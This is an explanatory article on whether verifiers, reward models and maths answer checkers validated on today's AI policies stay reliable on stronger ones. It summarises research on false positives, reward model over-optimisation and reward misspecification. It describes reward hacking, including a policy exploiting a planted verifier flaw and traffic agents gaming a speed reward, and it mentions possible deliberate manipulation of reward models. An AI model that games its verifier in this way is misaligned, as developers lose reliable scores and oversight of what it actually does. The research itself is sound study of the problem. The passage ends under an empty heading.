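# Do verifiers checked on today's AI models still work on stronger ones?

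## What a verifier is and what a stronger policy changes

A verifier is any procedure that decides whether an AI system's output is good. Examples include a test suite that runs a program and reports pass or fail, a script that compares the final answer to a maths problem with an answer key, and a proof checker that goes through a formal proof line by line. Other verifiers are neural networks. A reward model learns from examples to score answers, and a language model can act as a judge when given the question, the answer and grading instructions. Researchers call the system being judged the policy, a reinforcement learning term for the rule by which an agent chooses its next action. Today the policy is usually a large language model, sometimes with tools such as a browser or a command line.

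Verifiers have two main uses, measurement and training. To measure a policy, researchers run it on a fixed set of tasks and score it by the share of outputs the verifier accepts. In training by reinforcement learning, the policy produces several outputs for each task, the verifier scores them, and the training algorithm makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Selection, in which engineers draw many candidate outputs and keep the one with the best score, falls somewhere between the two. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists selection among the main applications of reward models.

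*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) gives three conditions for a programmatic verifier to be reliable: the check must run correctly, its acceptance conditions must capture the task, and the policy must have no way to interfere with it. A missing library can crash a test suite. A suite that tries only positive numbers leaves negative ones unchecked, and an agent with write access to the test files can edit them. The crash affects every policy, but the other two faults cause harm only once a policy writes code that fails on negative numbers or edits the tests.

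People check that a verifier is reliable on outputs from the policies they have, then use that verifier on stronger policies. A stronger policy solves more tasks because it is a newer model, was trained for longer, or has more computation or better tools.

### Validating a verifier

To validate a verifier, engineers collect outputs from one or more policies on a set of tasks and compare the verifier's verdict on each output with a more trusted one, called the reference judgement. The reference judgement may come from human experts, a stronger judge or tests that the policy never saw. A wrong output that the verifier accepts is a false positive, and a correct output that it rejects is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. Recall is the share of correct outputs that it accepts, and precision is the share of accepted outputs that are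 correct.

Many papers report plain agreement, the share of outputs on which verifier and reference coincide. This number flatters a verifier when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 90% of the outputs are correct, a verifier that accepts everything agrees with the reference 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

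Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given each side's rate of "correct" verdicts. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. The verifier that accepts everything gets 0, since pₒ and pₑ are both 0.9.

The reference judgement has errors too. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, observes that the reference is almost always a person, and that papers report the person's own error rate far less often than the agreement rate. This omission matters more with a stronger policy. Suppose the reference marks 1% of correct outputs wrong and makes no other mistakes. For a policy that succeeds 40% of the time, fewer than 1 in 100 of the outputs marked wrong are actually correct. For a policy that succeeds 98% of the time, about a third of them are, so a flawless verifier would appear to have a false positive rate of about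 33%.

### One verifier, several error rates

A verifier's error rate depends on which policy produced the solutions it judges. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly, using 15 language models both as policies and as verifiers. Every verifier judged solutions from every policy without access to an answer key. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate, the share of wrong solutions it accepted, was 32% for solutions from the small model Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Differences in the tasks explain little of this gap, because the comparison covers only problems on which every policy had produced at least one wrong answer.

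Zhou and colleagues examined samples to find out why, and found that weak policies contradict themselves or make surface-level errors, while strong ones tend to make an early mistake, such as a missed case, and then reason coherently from it to a well-structured wrong answer. These models are old, and judging without an answer key is hard, so we can infer little about other verifiers from the levels. The direction is better supported, since nearly all the verifiers showed it in three domains. For checkers that do compare with a reference answer, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, still calls it a hypothesis that errors shift with the policy.

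The dependence has a simple form. Wrong outputs fall into recurring kinds, or failure modes: a slip in arithmetic, a missed case, a fix that passes the visible tests only. Write wₘ for the share of a policy's wrong outputs that belong to mode m, and aₘ for the share of mode-m outputs that the verifier accepts. Then

false positive rate = Σₘ wₘ · aₘ

The acceptance rates aₘ describe the verifier. The shares wₘ describe the policy and the tasks, so the sum belongs to all three together.

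Real acceptance rates differ a great deal between modes. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that look for made-up citations, three verifiers caught 92% to 100% of the fakes from adversarial strategies, but only 66% to 73% of those generated by a language model. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), a verifier for program repairs rejected 91% of wrong programs when the errors were of the kinds in its training data. On the same software issues, it rejected 74% of the wrong repairs that independent systems had produced in the ordinary way. The lower rate is the one to expect in use, and a validation set of familiar errors would not have revealed it.

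### A worked example

In this invented example, a verifier has a recall of 95% and accepts 1% of wrong outputs in mode A and 90% of those in mode B. The current policy succeeds on 40% of tasks, and B makes up 0.05% of its wrong outputs. The verifier's false positive rate on this policy is therefore 0.9995 × 1% + 0.0005 × 90%, or about 1.04%. Engineers who check 1,000 of these wrong outputs have about a 61% chance (0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding no example of B. Most teams would conclude, correctly for this policy, that they have a very good verifier.

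A stronger policy succeeds on 80% of tasks, and B makes up 30% of its wrong outputs. The false positive rate is now 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 90% = 27.7%.

| Invented example | Current policy | Stronger policy |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 40% | 80% |
| Share of mode B among wrong outputs | 0.05% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 1.04% | 27.7% |
| Precision | 98.4% | 93.2% |
| Agreement with the reference | 97.4% | 90.5% |
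| Cohen's kappa | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Share of outputs accepted (the reported score) | 38.6% | 81.5% |

The false positive rate has risen by a factor of about 27, while precision has fallen by five points. Precision falls so little because the stronger policy produces fewer wrong outputs for the verifier to accept. Had the success rate stayed at 40%, precision would have dropped to about 70%. The reported score is even less informative. It is 1.4 points too low for the current policy and 1.5 points too high for the stronger one, so a reader of the benchmark would not notice that the verifier had become less reliable. Kappa changes more than agreement does, but computing it requires reference judgements on the stronger policy's outputs, which tend to be missing.

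A mode can also make up a larger share of errors without becoming more frequent. Suppose a policy makes 100 errors of mode A and 10 of mode B in a large batch, and its successor makes 10 of each. With the same acceptance rates, the false positive rate rises from 9% to 46%, although the expected number of accepted wrong outputs falls from 10 to 9. Judging whether a rise in the rate is a deterioration therefore requires checking the counts as well.

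*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that the same arithmetic applies to verifiers that give scores. It uses the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. Like the false positive rate, the AUC is a weighted sum over failure modes. In one experiment, a policy solved school maths problems, and success required both the right answer and a box around it. One verifier scored only the box. Training raised the share of boxed answers from 42% to 98%, and the verifier's AUC against overall success fell from 0.92 to 0.51. The verifier still scored boxed successes above unboxed answers almost every time, but hardly any unboxed answers remained. The overall AUC had therefore come to measure how well a format checker predicts correct answers, which it is not meant to do. Even a perfect format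 checker's AUC would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.52.

### What a clean sample rules out

According to the statistical "rule of three", if n independent samples contain no instance of a failure, its true frequency is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This bound is the frequency p at which all n samples would miss the failure with probability 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

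For the 1,000 wrong outputs in the example, the bound is 0.3%. The true share of B is 0.05%, so the bound is correct. The engineers would need about 6,000 wrong outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing B at least once. At this success rate, that means reference judgements on 10,000 outputs.

The bound applies only to the process that generated the samples, which is this policy on these tasks. It assumes that the next output comes from the same process, and a stronger policy breaks that assumption. In the example, B's share for the stronger policy is a hundred times the bound, even though the bound was calculated correctly. In a real case from *HALLMARK*, one verifier caught all 60 adversarial fakes, which puts its acceptance rate for such fakes below about 5%. The same verifier accepted 34% of the fakes from a language model.

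Engineers can reweight the old data to estimate the new policy's false positive rate if the old sample has plenty of examples of every error mode. If they know that B will be 30% of the new policy's errors, they can count each old example of B more heavily until the proportions match. If the sample contains no B, every choice of weights gives a false positive rate near 1%. A single example of B is still too few, because it would carry 30% of the total weight. The estimate would be about 31% if the verifier accepted that one output and about 1% if it rejected it. Engineers also need the new proportions to set the weights, and the only direct way to learn them is to examine the new policy's outputs.

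Fresh data has the opposite gap. Cieślak and Łubiński point out that a policy that has mastered a requirement no longer produces failures of that kind, so a verifier retrained on its outputs cannot learn to catch them. Correct labels do not make up for the missing examples. In a test on short comments labelled for emotions, a verifier with correct labels but only eight examples of its own failure mode reached an AUC of 0.545, little better than chance. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend keeping the old failures in the data, which seems sound for validation sets too.

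Running the same verifier several times and requiring every run to accept removes fewer errors than it would if the runs were independent. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) treats the chance of wrong acceptance as a property of each wrong output, so some errors nearly always get through, and the errors that survive one check are mostly the ones that will survive the next. In Han's calculation, half the answers start out correct, one check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and repeated verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. Five independent checks would make 99.8% of the surviving answers correct. With the correlation, the figure is 95.3%, so about twenty times as many of the surviving answers are wrong. This result is theoretical and has been tested only on synthetic data, but Han concludes from it that engineers should measure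 a verifier on the errors of the same policy it will judge, which the sum over failure modes also supports.

### Policy shift, task shift and optimisation pressure

Three different things can change between validation and use, and they call for different evidence.

Policy shift is a change in the outputs caused by a change in the policy. Zhou and colleagues' results on weak and strong policies are an example. The new policy need not be stronger, since models' outputs also differ in length and style. Liu and colleagues report an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% when some words in the responses were replaced with random ones.

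Task shift, a change in the tasks, often accompanies policy shift because researchers move to harder tasks once a policy solves nearly all the old ones, but its effect can be quite different. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, harder problems had no consistent effect on how often verifiers caught wrong solutions, but they made verifiers reject more correct ones. The verifiers tended to work out their own solution for comparison, and that solution was more often wrong on hard problems. A stronger policy on harder tasks can therefore raise both false positives and false negatives while the share of outputs accepted stays the same.

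Optimisation pressure arises when engineers use the verifier's verdicts to train or select a policy. The policy's outputs then shift towards whatever the verifier accepts, rightly or wrongly. In the invented verifier example, if the current policy never solves a task, all its outputs on that task are wrong. B makes up 0.05% of those outputs, but 4.3% of the ones the verifier accepts. If training made the policy reproduce exactly the mix of its accepted outputs, B would make up 4.3% of the next round's outputs and about 80% of those accepted. Real training doesn't reproduce the mix so exactly, but in principle two rounds of selection are enough to make a mode that most validation samples would miss the dominant one.

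Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A verifier in a training loop is both a measure and a target, so training tends to widen any gap between what the verifier accepts and what its designers wanted. The result is called reward hacking, where the policy gets the verifier's approval without accomplishing the intended task. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) classes reward hacking as a special case of false positives and claims that no fixed reward function stays effective as policies improve.

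Under this pressure, the damage an error does depends more on its structure than on its rate. Gupta and Joshi compare two experiments. In one, the experimenters flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions at random, and a model still improved from 5% to 72% on a maths benchmark, against 76% with clean rewards. In the other, the verifier had a planted flaw that made it accept wrong answers containing the word "python". The trained model solved 0.6% of tasks at the first attempt, against 85.6% with a clean verifier. A policy can learn to exploit a flaw like this by writing the word, but it cannot learn to cause random errors. It has to come across the flaw before it can learn to exploit it, so a verifier may work for a weak policy and fail for a stronger one under identical training.

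Training against a verifier also undoes its calibration. A common method estimates the error margin of a verifier's scores on held-out outputs with known results. The margin is valid as long as later outputs come from the same distribution, but Wan and colleagues explain that training against the verifier changes the distribution with every round. They therefore treat average accuracy as a fair guide when a score only ranks outputs produced without regard to it, but warn that when a policy is optimised against the score, wrongly accepting even one rare kind of output can be enough to make the score unreliable.

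### Ways to fail

A verifier may accept more wrong outputs from a stronger policy. If it does, benchmark scores are too high and training rewards the wrong behaviour.

The verifier may reject more correct outputs, for example because the stronger policy finds valid solutions that the verifier's author did not foresee. Scores are then too low, and training discourages correct outputs. It is easy to conclude wrongly that the policy has stopped improving.

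A verifier may also lose the ability to tell good outputs from bad ones. Gupta and Joshi measure this ability with Youden's index, J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate. At J = 1 every verdict is right, and at J = 0 the verifier accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often, so its verdicts carry no information. In the invented example, J falls from 0.94 to 0.67. The training signal can also disappear when the verifier makes no errors. Many training algorithms compare several outputs for the same task, and when all of them receive the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that task. This happens when every candidate program passes a test suite, even if some of the programs are much better than others in ways the tests do not cover.

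## Reward models trained on an earlier policy's answers

Most reward models learn from the outputs of one policy and then score the outputs of another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, engineers first train a language model to imitate example answers. They sample pairs of answers from this initial policy, and people pick the one they prefer from each pair. Another network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The engineers then train the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and its answers gradually stop resembling the ones that people compared.

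The fitting step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer to a prompt has a numerical reward R, and that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability

P(a preferred to b) = σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A difference of 1 in reward means people choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Both answers in every pair come from the initial policy, so the network can predict held-out choices very well without having scored any other kind of answer.

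Engineers usually limit the drift with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy and the initial one. For each answer the current policy gives, they divide its probability under the current policy by its probability under the initial one. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the current policy concentrates on answers that the initial policy rarely gave.

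### Frozen reward models

An early demonstration of the problem comes from Atari games, where the game's own score serves as the reference judgement. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) froze the best reward model from an earlier training run and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The score predicted by the reward model rose throughout training, while the actual game score rose at first and then collapsed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the experiment.

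The loopholes the new agent found stayed open because nobody labelled its play any more. Nothing suggests that it was more capable than the old agent. Leike and colleagues add that a reward model has to be right about behaviour the agent has not tried yet, to draw it towards good strategies and keep it away from bad ones. By construction, the training data contains little of that behaviour.

In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) measured the decline in language models. They used simple writing tasks in which a program could compute the true reward, such as the number of different nouns in a short passage. They trained a reward model on 50,000 comparisons, froze it, and repeatedly checked it on pairs of answers from the policy as it trained. On most tasks the reward model's accuracy fell as training went on, and at some points it was about 50%, no better than chance.

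In a second experiment, Singhal and colleagues kept updating a reward model with new labels on the current policy's answers. Its accuracy held up or improved, while the accuracy of the original model lagged behind. The answers therefore still differed in ways that a reward model could learn. This is evidence against a harmless explanation for the fall in accuracy, which is that an improving policy's two answers to a prompt become too alike for any verifier to rank. The updated model needed only 1,600 initial comparisons and 1,000 to 4,000 new ones, and the policies trained with it reached higher true rewards than those trained with 50,000 comparisons of the initial policy's answers. Most of this work used models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters on artificial tasks. Updating helped less in a more realistic chat experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model.

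### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before the reward model's scores become unreliable. Tracking human opinion of a policy throughout training would take a huge number of judgements, so they replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they defined as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores throughout.

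They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was selection by proxy score from n answers, known as best-of-n sampling. For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the initial policy follows from n alone:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score R well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

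The coefficient α measures how much the policy gains as it starts to move, and β measures how quickly the gain erodes. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) with best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues give their fitted coefficients only in plots, so the table below uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n.

| Number of answers, n | KL divergence | Gold score (invented coefficients) |
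|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The average proxy score of the chosen answer cannot fall as n grows, because adding answers to a sample cannot lower its highest score. An engineer who watched only the proxy score would therefore see steady progress from the first row to the last.

One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, "A sponge" scored highest on the proxy, and the gold model also rated it well (0.48). Among 100 answers, a sentence about a tornado scored highest on the proxy (0.90), but its gold score was −0.34. Among 30,000, an explanation of potholes scored highest on the proxy, and its gold score was 0.55. Results for single prompts are this erratic, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts.

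Random error in the proxy explains part of the gap between the two scores. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for high noise. On average, the share of the gain that is real equals the variance of the true score divided by the variance of the proxy score. If the true score and the noise have equal variance, that share is half. Under this model, harder selection never lowers the average true score.

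The score can fall only if the relation between proxy and truth changes as the answers leave the range of the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on the initial policy's outputs, among which longer answers were always better. It may learn that longer is better without limit. They attribute most of β to changes of this kind, and β shrank smoothly as the reward model's size increased.

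The decline was also predictable. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the formula still fit. In principle, an engineer could make the same kind of forecast for a real reward model and stop optimising near the predicted peak. But the forecast needs reference judgements for the early part of the curve, and it covers only one policy and one optimisation method. A KL penalty did not improve the trade-off in their experiments, because it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier.

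According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Rafailov and colleagues observed the same rise and fall in 2024, even in methods that optimise the policy directly on preference data without a separate reward model. The paper also notes that the 2022 results contain no explicit law for the number of comparisons. Engineers would need such a law to work out how far a policy can move with a given set of preferences.

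### Policy size

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a larger policy exploits a reward model more. They optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters and one with 6 billion against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, then repeated the reinforcement learning experiment with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The larger policy did not over-optimise more. It started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. The gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

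This surprised Gao and colleagues, who had thought the larger policy might peak much earlier. The larger policy also moved less from its starting point over the same number of reinforcement learning steps. The result remains the best-known evidence against a simple rule that bigger policies exploit reward models more.

This comparison covers only two policy sizes, a factor of five apart, from one model family and with the same fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues say a wider range might reveal a trend. They also expect their experiments to miss deliberate manipulation of the reward model, because their policies are too weak for it, and warn that the fitted laws might break down once policies are capable of it. The experiments also use a gold reward model in place of human judges, so they cannot show whether a stronger policy is better at writing answers that look good to people but are not.

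### Thresholds in agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) reached a much less reassuring result in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty reward functions by hand for four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained agents whose networks differed in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment, and compared the faulty reward with the true one.

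For five of the nine reward functions, the true reward fell as the agents grew. In four of these, three in traffic and one in the COVID simulation, it fell abruptly at a certain size because the agents switched strategies. In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars on a slip road that joined a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey time, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption, but large ones stopped their cars on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped cars never arrived.

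The COVID agents' reward left out the political backlash to restrictions. Larger networks learned to impose restrictions before hospitals filled up, which served health and the economy but would have been unpopular. In the insulin task, the damage grew gradually. Larger networks were rewarded for reducing medical risk and did so by giving more insulin, which raised the total cost to the patient.

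Network size made no such difference in Riverraid. One version rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks flew better and scored more points. In another version, the training reward gave too little weight to smooth flying. There the true reward did not fall with network size, but over longer training it rose along with the training reward and then fell.

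Most of these rewards would have passed an ordinary validation. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the faulty reward and the true one in a sample of runs. It was positive in all but one of the cases they tested, even for trained agents that were exploiting the faulty reward. They also tried to detect bad agents by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each of their detectors had an AUC below 0.6, close to chance, on at least one task.

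The two 2022 papers are compatible because they compared policies under different conditions. Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal distances from their starting points. Those policies were language models that could already write competent answers, and optimisation changed how likely they were to give each one. Pan and colleagues trained agents from scratch, so network size affected which strategies the agents could learn, and they did not compare agents at equal distances. If they had plotted the traffic agents by distance, a large network that discovered a new strategy might have appeared simply as a policy that had moved far from its starting point.

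The range of sizes matters too, because a comparison of two sizes can easily miss a threshold. Two traffic agents on the same side of the threshold would also have looked alike.

The flaws in the two rewards probably differed too. A learned reward model tends to have many errors scattered across the space of answers, and a policy of either size will meet some of them if it writes enough answers, so the mix of errors was presumably similar for both of Gao and colleagues' policies. The traffic reward had one large flaw that only the larger networks learned to exploit, so that failure mode went from absent to dominant. If this reading is right, a policy's size is a poor guide to the risk, which depends more on whether the policy can reach a strategy that its predecessor could not. Neither paper offers a way to find that out beforehand for a language model.

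### Refitting the reward model

Some developers responded to over-optimisation by collecting new preferences at intervals during training, and others avoided learned rewards where they could. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) recounts that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rejected neural reward models for reasoning tasks because of reward hacking and cost. In DeepSeek-V4, the policy itself grades answers with the help of rubrics, in place of a reward model that outputs a single score.

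Gao and colleagues calculated what new preferences should achieve. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, and engineers train a new reward model on fresh labels before each stage. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The gain over a single frozen reward model is βd ln k. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score under a frozen reward model peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.5 and falls to 1.35 by d = 8. Four stages of length 2 would bring it to 5.78 over the same total distance. The calculation is probably too optimistic, since the formula has to fail for very short stages and Gao and colleagues did not test it. Singhal and colleagues' results are at least consistent with a gain from using stages.

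New labels are expensive, and Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) try to do without them in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Let θ° be the parameters that best predict people's choices between the initial policy's answers, and θ* the parameters that best predict their choices between the current policy's answers. More comparisons of the initial policy's answers bring the reward model closer to θ°, but training the current policy requires θ*, and the two generally coincide only at the first training step. From the second step on, the reward model's parameters are an inconsistent estimate of θ*, meaning that they would not approach it even with unlimited data from the initial policy.

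The argument assumes that the network cannot represent people's preferences exactly. If it could, one set of parameters would be best for both policies. A real network can only approximate those preferences, and training makes it most accurate on the kinds of answer that the initial policy gives often.

The proposed remedy is importance weighting. When refitting the reward model, Ackermann and colleagues multiply the contribution of each old pair (a, b) by

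w = [π_new(a) · π_new(b)] / [π_old(a) · π_old(b)]

where π(a) is the probability that a policy gives answer a. If the new policy is three times as likely to give one answer and twice as likely to give the other, the pair counts six times. People's verdicts on the old pairs stay valid, so nobody has to label anything. In theory, the refitted parameters approach the best achievable fit for the new policy as the number of pairs grows.

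The weighting increases random error. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound with a term proportional to W/√N, where W is the largest weight and N is the number of pairs. If W grows tenfold, keeping that term constant takes a hundred times as many pairs. Weights can become very large for long texts. If each token in a 200-token answer becomes 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times as likely.

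Ackermann and colleagues tested the method with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, as Gao and colleagues had done. The table shows how often the gold model rated the policy's answer above a reference answer. The corrected version uses three reward models in succession, two of them refitted with weights.

| Policy and task | Standard training | Corrected reward models |
|---|---|---|
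| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and the others come from one run each. The improvement appears in every row, but importance weighting may not be its main cause. To limit random error, Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. Unless the probabilities changed by a factor many orders of magnitude larger than one million, the reward model was refitted on almost the same data with almost the same weighting as before.

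The method also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the policy at the end of the previous stage, which lets the policy move further. In a single-run test, standard training reached a win rate of 59.6%. Changing only the penalty and keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, while the full method gave 68.6% with one refit of the reward model and 71.7% with two. Most of the gain over standard training came without correcting the reward model. These results are therefore weak evidence that reweighting repairs a reward model in practice, though the argument about inconsistency does not depend on them.

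The method also needs the initial policy's probability for every answer in the data. Ackermann and colleagues name this as a limitation because it rules out preferences collected from other policies. Like any reweighting of old data, the method cannot add kinds of answer missing from the sample.

### Evidence from 2026

The models in all these experiments are small or old by the standards of 2026. Newer evidence comes from coding agents, which work on a software problem over dozens of steps by reading files, running commands and editing code. A learned critic is trained to predict from an unfinished attempt whether the final result will pass the tests. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that such critics can be sensitive to changes in the policy and in the scaffold, the program that connects the language model to its tools.

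One study compared several verifiers on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, by having each choose among eight attempts per issue. One verifier, OpenHands Critic, was trained on recorded attempts from outside the experiment. With the language model Nemotron 3 Ultra as the policy, choosing at random solved 58.6% of the issues, and the critic's choices solved between 57.8% and 60.4%, depending on how much of each attempt it saw. With Qwen 3.6 27B, choosing at random solved 64.5%, and the critic's choices solved between 63.4% and 64.6%. Choosing a correct attempt whenever there was one would have solved 76.2% with Nemotron and 78.6% with Qwen.

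The critic was therefore close to useless on both policies. We can't tell from these figures how much of the failure is due to the shift, because they don't include the critic's performance on the agents it learned from. The unfinished attempts did contain useful information, since Yao and colleagues' own method, in which a language model grades attempts by rubrics written for the task, reached 67.6% and 71.4%. SWE-RM, a learned verifier that judges complete attempts and was trained on a large mixture of strong models' work, did about three points better than chance on both policies. This is consistent with varied training data helping a learned verifier transfer, though SWE-RM also had the advantage of seeing how each attempt ended.

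Agnihotri and Kapoor offer contrary evidence. They work for FuturixAI and tested the company's own reward model, which has 26.1 billion parameters. Given a maths problem and an answer, it outputs the probability that the answer is correct, without access to an answer key. They calibrated it by fitting two numbers on 1,024 labelled answers from other language models, then made no further changes to it. They used it to train Qwen3-1.7B, a policy with 1.7 billion parameters, for 100 steps and checked the reward model's verdicts against the answer key throughout.

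The policy's accuracy on a standard set of 500 maths problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the answer key gave 76.9%, and training with random rewards raised accuracy by only 0.65 points, so the improvement came from the reward model. Over the 25,600 answers that the policy produced in training, the gap between the predicted probability of success and the actual success rate stayed stable, and Agnihotri and Kapoor saw no sign of reward hacking. A calibration on other models' answers carried over to this policy, which may be their most useful finding for the transfer question. The average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was 0.074, about half that of an ordinary language-model judge built on the same base model.

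The stability is weaker evidence than it looks. One hundred steps of 32 problems each are less than one pass through the 5,584 training problems, and the policy improved by less than five points, so the mix of its outputs may have changed little. The Atari agents and the policies in Gao and colleagues' experiments also improved at first by the true measure, and a run that ends during this phase can't show whether a decline would have followed. A stable average could also hide a rare exploit. If 0.5% of the answers had wrongly received full reward, the average gap would have moved by at most half a percentage point.

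The relative strength of the two models matters even more. The reward model was about fifteen times the size of the policy, but the concern is about policies that are as strong as their verifiers or stronger. The experiment came closer to that case when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on the 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed. The reward model gave the policy's answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, and 17% of them were. The policy still improved, to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% with the answer key, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. A stronger policy would solve many of these problems, but developers would then train it on harder ones, where most of its answers would again be wrong and the reward model would have to identify the wrong answers.

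## Answer checkers for mathematics

An answer checker compares a solution's final answer with an answer key. Problems that ask for a proof have no such key. Gupta and Joshi recount that most open reasoning models learned from answer checkers or from tests run on programs, and that researchers widely assumed these rewards were hard to game.

Suppose a problem asks for an angle, the answer key gives π/4 and the policy answers 45°. A rule-based checker extracts the answer, standardizes the notation and applies hand-written rules to check whether it equals the key. It rejects 45° unless its author wrote a rule for converting degrees. A model-based checker is a language model that compares the two expressions, often by writing out the conversion, and it would probably accept 45°. A hybrid checker runs the rules first and passes only the answers they reject to a language model. The model can accept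 some of those answers but can't reverse an acceptance by the rules, so the hybrid's recall and false positive rate are both at least as high as those of the rules alone.

### Correct answers that rules reject

In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (2025, later revised as *From Accuracy to Robustness*), Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested three widely used rule-based checkers on 8,000 answers, 2,000 for each of four sets of maths problems. GPT-4o provided the reference judgements by comparing each answer with the key. On a sample of 200 answers, its agreement with two human annotators had a kappa of 0.93.

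The table gives each checker's recall on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest of the four policies in the test. The last column comes from a separate test on WebInstruct-Verified, a set of problems from physics, finance and other subjects.

| Rule-based checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
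| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Precision was at least 99% on every maths set and 98% on general science, so an answer that passes the rules is almost certainly right. The paper's headline figure, an average recall of 86%, is for the VERL checker alone, and the other two average 92% and 93%. The problem sets are also easier than most for rule-based checkers, since their compilers mostly chose problems with short answers that rules can check.

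These false negatives also distort measurement. On the Minerva Math benchmark, the untrained policy, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 25.7% when rules checked its answers and 39.0% when GPT-4o did. Huang and colleagues then trained four copies of this policy, each with a different checker. The copy trained with rules alone ranked last when scored by rules (37.5%, against 40.4% to 43.0% for the others) but first when scored by GPT-4o (53.3%, against 47.1% to 52.2%). Gaps of a few points between single training runs may be chance, but the untrained policy's 13-point gap between the two checkers is too large to be chance.

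### Policy strength, answer format and difficulty

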